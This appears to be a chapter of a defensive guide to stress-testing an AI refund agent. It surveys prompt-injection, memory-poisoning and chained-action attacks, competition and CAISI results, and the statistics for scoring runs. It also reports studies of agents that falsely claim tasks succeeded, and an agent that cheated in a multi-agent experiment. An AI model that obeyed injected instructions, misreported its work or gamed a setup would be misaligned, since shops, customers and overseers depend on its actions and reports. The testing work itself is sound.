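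The grid also leaves out timing. Cutting the limit before the agent looks up the order is a different test from cutting it afterwards, but both count as the same setting.

### If it can be listed, it can be an ordinary test

A developer could fairly object that the grid is only a list, so everything in it can go into the automatic test suite. AWS similarly advises owners to keep failure scenarios as a regression suite that blocks a release when results get worse, and to review and expand the suite every quarter. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written acceptance criteria for each scenario.

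The developer is right about the grid, since a program can run all 32 combinations overnight. People should spend the quarterly exercise on conditions that aren't on the list instead of running those combinations by hand. The shop's own staff chose the eight conditions and their settings, so the list leaves out anything they overlooked. An outsider might ask what happens when a customer paid partly with a gift card, or when the clocks go back and two refunds have the same timestamp.

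People can also notice results that no script checks for. In run B, a script would pass the agent if the refunds totaled $150. A tester who read the emails might see that the two copies had sent the customer eleven apologies, which no rule had forbidden.

Vaid's experiments show how a discovery becomes an ordinary test. In one experiment, Vaid put agents to work together and waited to see what they did, and one of them cheated. In several later experiments, Vaid planted a record in which that cheat had been accepted and checked whether a single agent copied it, which is a test anyone can now run.

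## Attacking the agent

The adversarial part of the exercise uses the same replica of the refund agent and the same forbidden outcomes as the fault tests, but adds an attacker who wants the agent to fail. Unlike a fault such as a payment service timeout, an attacker can see that the agent coped and try something else, so the red team has to invent attacks during the exercise as well as repeat old ones.

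### Kinds of attack

In the simplest attack, a customer directly asks the agent for something the shop's rules forbid and keeps pressing. The customer may claim to be a manager, or start with a reasonable request and expand it over several emails.

Indirect prompt injection, which reaches the agent through material such as a product review, an attachment or a delivery update, tends to work better than asking the agent directly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in spring 2025 in which 5.7% of direct attacks and 27.1% of indirect ones succeeded. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an improper refund, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. Indirect attacks also worked more often in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct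 attacks worked, compared with an average of 3.77% of attacks hidden in content.

The agent's reply may give no sign that an attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which most scenarios required the agent to take the harmful action and send the user a final message that concealed it.

In a memory attack, the attacker gets a false entry into the agent's notes in one session, and the agent acts on it days later while handling an honest customer's claim. Reco, a security vendor, tests memory as a third route into an agent, alongside user messages and the replies from tools. At the shop, the team would plant the entry in one run, reset everything except the notes, and then send an ordinary email. The usual full reset after each run would erase the entry before the agent could act on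 it.

Some attackers have no access of their own and use the agent's. The refund agent can look up any customer's order because its job requires it, so a stranger might persuade it to look up somebody else's without stealing a password or breaking any software. The risk depends on whether the harness limits each lookup to the orders of the customer who wrote in or leaves that decision to the model.

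Chains of individually harmless steps are the hardest attacks to anticipate. Suppose the agent may correct a delivery address and send a free replacement for a lost parcel. Both actions are routine, but a thief could combine them to receive a replacement for another customer's coffee machine, and a check on either action alone would pass. The team can look for chains by listing every action the agent may take without approval and asking what each one makes possible.

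The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) sorts attacks on agents into twelve categories. The list is useful for finding gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show how often each kind of attack succeeds, so the shop can't use it to decide which attacks to worry about most.

| Category | What the team might try on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Authorization and control hijacking | Trigger a power that no customer should be able to trigger |
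| Checker out of the loop | Get a large refund through without an approval request reaching staff |
| Critical system interaction | Make the agent send damaging commands to the payment or stock system |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Replace the shop's policy with a forged one |
| Hallucination exploitation | Lead the agent to invent a rule or an order and then act on it |
| Impact chain and blast radius | See how much further one success can take an attacker |
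| Knowledge base poisoning | Alter the help pages that the agent consults |
| Memory and context manipulation | Plant a false note, or bury the rules under a very long email thread |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Pass a forged request through the stock agent |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Send work that runs up the model bill or blocks the queue |
| Supply chain and dependencies | Tamper with a tool or software library that the harness loads |
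| Untraceability | Cause a refund that nobody can trace from the logs |

The shop doesn't need twelve equal sets of tests. If a category has no scenario, though, somebody should write down why.

### Old and new attacks on the same model

The best evidence for inventing attacks comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical article from January 2025, describes an experiment on agents running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

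AgentDojo, a public test kit from the university ETH Zurich, simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task and encounters an attack in the data it reads. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

The October version of the model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest of those attacks worked 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute. The joint team developed new attacks specifically for this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks, and tested them on other workspace tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time.

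Testing on held-back tasks matters because an attack can succeed only because of how one task happens to be worded. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though the team had developed them only in the workspace. A real attacker may therefore need to know very little about the agent's environment.

A company that only reran AgentDojo's attacks after the upgrade would have seen the success rate fall and reported an improvement in security. The new version may well have been safer, though CAISI doesn't report how the old one would have fared against the new attacks. But the 11% success rate covered only attacks that were already public, and a thief can use others. A thief can also rent the same model and practise on it for weeks without emailing the shop.

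The successful attacks were both new and made for this model, so the experiment can't show how much each property contributed to the jump from 11% to 81%. Downloading a fresher list of attacks may achieve less than that jump suggests, so the red team needs time to probe the shop's own agent.

CAISI's staff also found that the kit omitted some serious harms. They added tasks such as running a program from an unknown website, sending out a user's files and emailing personalised phishing links, and the agent frequently complied. Repeating an attack raised its chance of success, so an attacker who can send a shop many emails has an advantage.

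### What the public competitions found

Gray Swan, a security company, ran the 2025 competition from March 8 to April 6 with support from the UK institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. They caused more than 62,000 policy violations, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour. The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. Most of the models broke nearly every rule within 10 to 100 tries.

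The competition that Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026 focused on indirect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The large drop from the 2025 rates does not measure progress, because the two competitions counted attempts differently and the later one also required concealment.

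The rules in the later competition favoured the attackers, who could read the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But each attack had only a single turn to work, so the results show little about corrupted memory or long chains of steps. They also don't measure how often real attacks occur.

For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and did not plateau, so the contestants had not run out of working attacks when the competition closed. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the same trick with one word changed counted again, and not every success revealed a new weakness. One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with minimal changes. If a red team at the shop finds successes at a steady rate all week, it should look for a shared cause before it adds more to the count.

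Attacks on strong models also carried over to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team with limited time can develop some of its attacks on the most resistant model it can get and then try them on its own agent.

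The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, a developer of open AI models, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a new three-week public contest with large prizes, which targets production agent harnesses. In the earlier competition, the organisers had asked suppliers to switch off their extra filters because they wanted to test the models alone. The move to production harnesses is important because a shop's attackers face the model, the harness and the filters together.

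Gray Swan also turns attacks from these rounds into a fixed benchmark, on which attack success rates have fallen quickly. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate for the best model from any other company was 16.5%. Anthropic later reported 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

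The same system card gives Opus 5 a score of 4.8%, more than twice its July figure. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark results it reports, for a total of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. It also started running the tests with safety filters that can hand a request to an older model, so the added attacks may not explain the whole rise. Opus 5 looked much less secure on the changed test, although nobody describes the model itself as having changed.

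Anthropic reports scores only for models that the contestants had not attacked, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its rivals. This makes the comparison fairer, but each score then measures only how a model handles attacks made for other models. Someone who wants the shop's money will tailor attacks to the model the shop uses.

### Later models and attackers that adapt

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and AgentDojo's standard attack has become a weak test of the best models. Reflection ran the attack on 11 models in November 2026, using its own harness. The attack worked less than 1% of the time on five of them and 3.1% on Reflection's own model, Beam. Adding a short instruction to treat tool outputs as data, never as orders, cut Beam's figure to 0.3%.

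Gray Swan also attacked Beam with Shade, an AI attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each scenario. In prompt injection and several other areas, individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade still found at least one working attack in most scenarios. The scenarios and harness differed from those in Reflection's test, so the gap isn't due only to the attacker. A shop that had seen only the 0.3% would still have underestimated what a persistent attacker could do.

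The same contrast appeared with Fable 5.1, where a single attack from the fixed benchmark succeeded 0.1% of the time, while Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on coding tasks. Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions switched on, its success rate fell to 2.05%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success fell to 18. Gray Swan had trained Shade on those 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, an advantage that real attackers usually lack.

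The kind of test can change which model looks safer. On the fixed benchmark in July, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, with 2.0% against 5.9%. Against Shade, with the detectors off and the models free to reason before answering, Opus 5 failed in 27 of 40 scenarios and Sonnet 5 in 7. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. None of these tests involves refunds, so a manager who picks a model from one of the tables is largely guessing how the shop's own agent will perform.

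Direct requests give a similar result. *Reflection* first placed 13 models at a fixed point in a task where the next step would be harmful, and eight of them never took it. It then had an AI play a malicious user who changed tactics over up to 15 turns, and the same eight models went along with harmful requests in 4.4% to 37.0% of cases. Part of the increase comes from stricter scoring, since a model could fail for taking one step towards the harm even if it refused later. But all eight had perfect scores on the fixed test, so it could not have helped anyone choose between them. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, likewise found that single-message attacks and longer conversations rank models differently.

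### People, automated tools and AI attackers

A red team can attack by hand, run a tool that works through a catalogue of known attacks, or give an AI attacker a goal and let it choose its own approach. These methods overlap, since many tools now use a model to reword their attacks.

| | Cost | Coverage | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High for each attempt | Few attempts, but on any part of the shop, including staff and procedures | Best source of new ideas |
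| Automated tool | Low once somebody has connected it | Every attack in its catalogue, on every input, after every change | Little beyond the catalogue |
| AI attacker | Model fees, plus people's time to check results | Thousands of attempts that respond to the agent's behaviour | Many new variants, but few comparisons with experts |

Human red-teamers work slowly. Reflection's own red team made just over 2,000 attempts in 96 hours, or about 21 an hour, even with automated help on some topics. Human red-teamers are worth their cost because they find attacks that can be reused. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a few skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Four of the five most reusable attack templates, including the one that worked in 21 scenarios, each came from a single person. The $40,000 prize fund works out at about $4.60 per successful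 attack, excluding the cost of the models and the organisers' time.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are particularly useful against models that already resist known attacks. But a large crowd doesn't guarantee a hard test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, which cost $500 in model fees, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of rules about email, so the result is encouraging for a shop whose agent also reads email. However, participants averaged three attempts each, compared with about 585 in the Gray Swan competition. Willison still advises against using an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

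Automated tools are the easiest way to check that old attacks still fail. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, can translate, encode and reword attacks and hold multi-turn conversations. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide points out that PyRIT tests a model's behaviour and does not run real agents. If the shop tested only the refund agent's model, PyRIT could record a reply that agrees to a forbidden refund, but not whether the harness would have blocked the payment. To find that out, the shop would have to connect PyRIT to the replica and use the ledger to judge whether the attack succeeded.

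In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026), Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers argue that such toolkits take too much expertise, because an operator has to choose the attacks, combine them and rebuild the set-up when they fail. All three work for Dreadnode, whose AI attacker takes instructions in plain English. They report that the company's 674 attacks on Llama Scout pursued 68 harmful goals in 7,727 trials. That is about 2,600 trials an hour, more than a hundred times the pace of Reflection's team, although the targets and the units differ.

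The study by Dheekonda and colleagues is good evidence of speed but weak evidence of quality. It reports an 85% success rate but lists only 401 full successes (59.5%), along with 20 partial successes and 253 refusals. The 85% matches its count of 573 "findings", so at least 152 of those findings must be attacks that the model refused. The same AI model, Kimi K2, wrote and judged the attacks. No human experts worked on the same goals for comparison, and the company's estimate that the work would otherwise take weeks is based on its own experience.

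AI attackers also get many of their ideas from people. Gray Swan trains Shade partly on techniques from its competitions, so there is a delay before Shade can use what contestants discover. This dependence may not last. Gray Swan reports that in a December 2025 study with Stanford, purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at penetration testing, at a fraction of the cost. The study covered conventional computer systems, and attacks on an agent's judgement may require different skills. A shop should expect the balance between human and AI attackers to shift, and compare their results each quarter, recording who or what found each flaw and how many hours it took.

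### Dividing a quarter's effort

Nobody seems to have compared different ways of dividing a red team's time, so any split is a judgement. Suppose the shop can afford twenty person-days of attacks in a quarter, on top of the fault tests. A reasonable plan is:

1. Known attacks, two days. Somebody updates the tool's catalogue, runs all of it on the replica and confirms that the attacks arrived. This removes easy flaws before anyone spends expensive time on them.
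2. AI attacker, five days. The team gives it one forbidden outcome at a time and runs it overnight in the sealed replica. By day, people read every success and a sample of the failures, because an automatic judge can be wrong in both directions.
3. People, ten days. They concentrate on corrupted memory, borrowed permissions, chains of steps and whatever has changed since the last exercise. At least one of them should be new to the agent.
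4. Variants, three days. The AI attacker takes each attack that people found and tries it with other wording, other products and other routes into the agent. This reveals if developers are dealing with one odd email or a general weakness.

Human attackers get half the time because the shop's weekly automated attacks continue during the exercise. A shop without weekly attacks should give several of those days to the tool and the AI attacker instead. After the shop changes models, the AI attacker should get more time at the start, because attacks made for the old model may fail for reasons unrelated to the shop's defences.

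If the AI attacker succeeds in most scenarios on its first night, the shop should postpone the ten days of human work until developers have fixed the common cause. Otherwise it will pay experts to find more ways of exploiting a flaw it already knows about.

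## Scoring the results and deciding how many runs are enough

After a night of attacks on the replica, the shop has several hundred runs and must count those in which the agent broke a rule. The agent's replies are often wrong, so reading them is the quickest way to count but not a reliable one.

### Check what happened to the money

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service agents. A program compared the final state of each simulated system with what the task required, and found 1,730 failures. The agent claimed success in its last message in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result.

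Coding agents also give unreliable reports of their work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviews 45 failed programming tasks, 35 of which ended in a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent said it had verified every requirement.

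An agent may have good evidence for a false report. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which a database fault returned about once a second, whatever the agent did. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault, each time after a test that happened to succeed just before the fault came back. Checks on the database itself caught all 11 false reports.

The scenario's script should therefore check the shop's records after any queued payments have gone through. It should also check the harness's log of tool calls, because some violations don't show up in the final state. A $45 refund looks the same in the ledger whether or not the agent checked that the customer was entitled to it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, removed a required laboratory check from 38 correct runs of a medical agent, and the benchmark's grader accepted all 38.

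### Three possible results

The referees give every run one of three labels:

- Rule broken: the forbidden outcome happened.
- Attack resisted: the attack reached the agent, and the forbidden outcome did not happen.
- Attack never reached the agent: for example, the test mailbox rejected the email, or the run timed out before the agent opened it.

The attack success rate should exclude attacks that were never delivered. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 6 of 200 runs, but 40 of the attack emails were never delivered. The rate is 6 out of 160, or 3.75%, not 3%. If the shop counted all 200 runs and then repaired the mailbox before the next exercise, it would see seven or eight failures on average from the same agent and might conclude that the agent had got worse.

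Some cases need a scoring rule in advance. If the shop's real spam filter stops an attack, the run counts as resisted because the shop's defences worked. If a filter that exists only in the test environment stops it, the attack never reached those defences. The harness may also block a forbidden refund that the model requested. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only actions that agents carried out, which is sensible for the main figure. The shop should still count blocked requests separately, because only the harness prevented those refunds. A run that breaks a rule and then crashes counts as broken.

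Referees can find it hard to tell whether the agent read the attack. In *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, a program checked the final state and an AI judge handled the runs the program left unclear. A human expert agreed with the judge in 70 of 76 such runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had processed the planted text before it stopped. The shop can avoid most of this trouble by having the harness record the exact text it gives the model.

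### Errors made by AI judges

A script can add up refunds, but it can't easily detect whether a reply promises a customer something the shop doesn't offer. Many teams use a second model, called an AI judge, for such checks.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated refund desk much like the shop's, using 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one fault inserted in each. A judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of the correct runs. It also flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged, such as a skipped eligibility check, though it had no way to detect them. It flagged those faulty runs exactly as often as the correct runs they came from, so a tester who tried it only on faulty runs would have wrongly concluded that it could detect the faults.

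The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the correct runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The judge always caught one of the four, but it caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

False alarms matter most when real violations are rare. If 5% of runs were faulty, staff would read roughly ten false alarms from the reply-only judge for every real one.

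Judges can err in either direction. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed 6,642 chat responses that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and confirmed only 1,437 of them. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced sample of these responses. Panels of judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges often gave the same wrong answer. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports 112 false alarms and only 2 missed violations by a judge of agents with memory. The false alarms in both papers would make an agent look less safe than it is. Advani's judges had the opposite weakness, as they tended to mark a job as done when the agent's closing message was confident.

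Most of these judges were small or are now old, and the best current models may do better. The harmful-chat sample also contained only responses that one judge had flagged, which made it unusually difficult. But the shop can't assume that its own judge is accurate, and even a fairly good one can distort a low rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic:

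measured rate = (true rate × share of violations caught) + ((1 − true rate) × share of harmless runs flagged)

Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 2% of runs, and the judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs. The measured rate is 1.8% + 4.9% = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and most of the flagged runs are harmless. If the developers then halve the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls only to about 5.9%.

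It is therefore best to use scripts to check whatever can be verified from the ledger and logs, and to use the AI judge only for the rest. In Ghafouri's medical test, AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record caught 97% of the inserted errors. The sample of passed runs that people read will show roughly how many violations the shop's judge misses.

### What a clean result proves

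Suppose the agent resists all 60 attacks in a scenario. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 5%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit.

| Runs with no failures | Highest true rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in 10,000 attacks |
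|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,390 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The shop can use the same calculation to work out how many runs it needs to find a rare fault. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of runs, it needs 299 runs, because the chance of missing the fault every time is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. That is too many to do by hand for every scenario, but a program can do them overnight for the few scenarios that matter most.

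The table is valid only if every run is a fresh sample of the attacks the shop cares about. Sixty runs made up of six emails sent ten times each don't meet that condition. If each email either always works or never does, the shop has made only six observations, and no failures in six is compatible with a true failure rate of 39%. Sending one email 60 times gives a good estimate for that email but very little information about others. To estimate a general rate, writing more emails is usually better than repeating the same ones.

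Even 1,000 clean runs describe only the attacks that the team thought of.

### One success or a perfect record

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 0.5% of the time therefore has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A success rate that looks negligible in a report may be high enough for an attacker who can send 100 emails for free.

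CAISI's hijacking experiments show a case where this formula fails. The staff tried the attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when one success in 25 attempts was enough. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been almost 100%.

The formula fails because the tasks differed in difficulty, and repeating an attack helps much less when it hardly ever works. Suppose an attack succeeds 71% of the time on each of four tasks and never on a fifth. The average success rate is 57% on the first attempt. After 25 attempts, the attack has almost certainly succeeded on the first four tasks but not on the fifth, so the average is 80%. CAISI's real tasks didn't divide so neatly, but the example shows why an average can't be put into the formula. The shop should calculate the chance for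 each scenario separately, or make the 25 attempts and count the scenarios in which at least one succeeds.

The 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts depends on how the attacker chooses emails. Suppose the 0.5% success rate is an average over 200 attack emails, one of which always works while the others never do. An attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 100 times has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding. One who picks again at random before each attempt has about a 39% chance, and one who knows which email works needs only one attempt.

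Whenever an attack succeeds, the team should rerun it perhaps 20 times to see whether it works every time or only sometimes. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on the same models and found that many did not work every time.

Unlike the attacker, the shop needs its agent to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

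These were single questions, chosen partly because some model had already answered them incorrectly, so the figures don't predict how an agent will handle refunds. The gap still matters to anyone reading a test report. If the refund agent had a 97% chance of handling each email correctly, independent of the others, it would have only about a 5% chance of handling 100 emails in a day without a mistake.

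### Comparing two quarters

In the October exercise, the agent breaks a rule in 12 of 200 runs (6%). The developers make changes, and in January it breaks a rule in 5 of 200 runs (2.5%). A manager will want to announce that the fixes worked.

A standard test asks how often a gap this large would appear by chance if nothing had changed. Across both quarters there were 17 failures in 400 runs, or 4.25%. At that rate, the difference between two sets of 200 runs has a standard error of about 2.02 percentage points. The observed difference is 3.5 points, so:

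z = 3.5 / 2.02 ≈ 1.7

This result falls short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, which requires a z above 1.96. If nothing had really changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 8% of the time. The fixes may still have worked, since the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 7.4 points to a rise of 0.4, and an improvement is more likely than not. The shop would need about 520 runs each quarter to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall from 6% to 2.5%.

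A team can manage with fewer runs by using the same 200 attack emails both times and comparing the results email by email. Suppose the five emails that succeed in January are all among the twelve that succeeded in October. Seven emails have stopped working and none has started. If nothing had changed, each of those seven would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and the chance of all seven going the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. The improvement is now statistically significant, even though the totals are the same as before. If none of the five had succeeded in October, the evidence would be weaker than the simple comparison suggests.

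This is a strong reason to measure trends with a fixed set of attacks. The starting state, the number of attempts and the judge must also stay the same. If the shop replaces its AI judge, it should run October's saved transcripts through the new one before comparing results.

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful for finding new weaknesses as developers fix the ones it exposes. The shop therefore also needs fresh attacks each quarter, as CAISI's experiment showed, and it should report the two results separately. A rise in the fresh set's success rate may only mean that the red team has improved. If last quarter's version of the agent is still available, the team can check this by running the fresh attacks on both versions.

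### Why rates from different exercises disagree

The shop's 2.5% usually isn't comparable with a figure from a supplier or a competition, because the two numbers measure different things.

The success rate of a red-team exercise depends heavily on which attacks are counted. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate was 3.2% of all attempts, the measure the organisers used, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that contestants submitted for judging. The organisers also built a benchmark from attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% on the benchmark, and the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5% in the competition and 45% on the benchmark.

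Chouldechova and colleagues found that published research often compares methods unfairly by giving them different numbers of tries. In one study of jailbreaks, a new method scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new method could use the best of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the established one had a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests with no jailbreak to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 elaborate methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

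They also found test requests that weren't harmful. One set, meant to break AI companies' usage rules, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, but the answer still raises its attack success rate. The shop would make the same mistake if it counted a $50 refund that its policy allows as a successful attack.

A judge's errors can also distort a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

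So the shop should never record a bare percentage. Next to each rate, it should write:

- the number of rule-breaking runs and the number of attacks that reached the agent
- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether one success was enough
- what the attacker knew and could reach
- where the attacks came from, and whether they had already beaten another model
- who or what judged the runs, and how often a person disagreed

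With these details, the shop can compare its results from quarter to quarter and usually see why someone else's figure differs. If a supplier won't provide them, the shop can't use the supplier's figure.

### Weighing frequency against harm

An overall success rate counts every violation equally. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's largest files before demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing it on that basis because it would do much more damage.

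The shop can make a rough adjustment by multiplying each failure rate by the likely loss. The losses below are invented, and the one for leaked details includes legal costs and lost customers.

| Forbidden outcome | Runs that broke the rule | Loss each time | Expected loss per 1,000 such attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop pays the same claim twice | 8 of 200 | $150 | $6,000 |
| More than $200 leaves without approval | 3 of 200 | $350 | $5,250 |
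| A stranger receives a customer's details | 1 of 200 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The leak is the rarest failure and by far the most expensive. Even if the $20,000 estimate were ten times too high, the leak would still be the first thing to fix, so the shop doesn't need a precise figure. The shop does need more runs, because one failure in 200 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%.

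An outcome that never occurred in testing shouldn't get an expected loss of zero. If staff switched the agent off in 60 runs and it issued no refunds afterward, the rate could still be nearly 5%, and the shop should use that figure when deciding what to test next. A few outcomes shouldn't be scored by multiplying probability by loss. An agent that keeps paying after being switched off could empty the account, so a single confirmed case should be enough to take it out of service.

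## Testing the incident response playbook during the exercise

To take the refund agent out of service, somebody has to notice that it is failing, believe the alarm, find the right switch and have permission to use it. The exercise's second purpose is to find out whether the shop's people and controls can do this before the losses mount. Unit tests cover only a small part of this process. A developer can use them to check that the alarm code sends a message when refunds pass a set total and that the revocation code cancels a key, but not whether anyone is carrying the phone that receives the message, or whether that person knows the agent has a second key.

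A red team's success rate doesn't measure this either. In August 2026, CISA published the results of two assessments it had run simultaneously at critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the testers took full control of both networks. Security staff at one organisation isolated machines within minutes, while the other learned of the intrusion only when CISA told it. The two tests weren't quite equal, because the more alert organisation stopped the first intrusion and the testers then continued as if it had succeeded (Bennet, 2026, *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*). Still, anyone who compared only the final results would have rated the two organisations the same.

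### The October 2026 guidance

The main US guidance on agents that overstep is a list of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. The list uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, so it doesn't imply an AI smarter than people.

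The agencies group the practices into five stages. The last column below applies them to the shop.

| Stage | Practices | What a drill at the shop could test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Whether the person on duty has the authority and the means to stop the agent |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Whether an alarm goes off, and whether the agent could silence it |
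| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity | Whether the refunds really stop and the logs survive |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | Whether staff restart the agent with a false note still in its memory |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Whether customers and the payment company learn what they need to know |

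The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may define the agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent, and the policies may be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both, but some of the agencies' examples of control incidents involve no hacking, such as unauthorised financial transactions.

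If the refund agent splits a $350 claim into two payments on its own initiative, and the shop considers the breach significant, the event is a control incident. If the harness blocks the second payment, it is probably a near-miss. If a customer's forged policy caused the split, the agencies regard the action as instructed, so the primary cause is an attack.

That distinction is hard to apply while money is leaving the account. When the alarm goes off, nobody knows whether the refunds come from a forged email, a bad note or the model's own choice, and it may take days to find out. The playbook should therefore begin with the same containment steps in every case, and staff can classify the incident after reading the logs.

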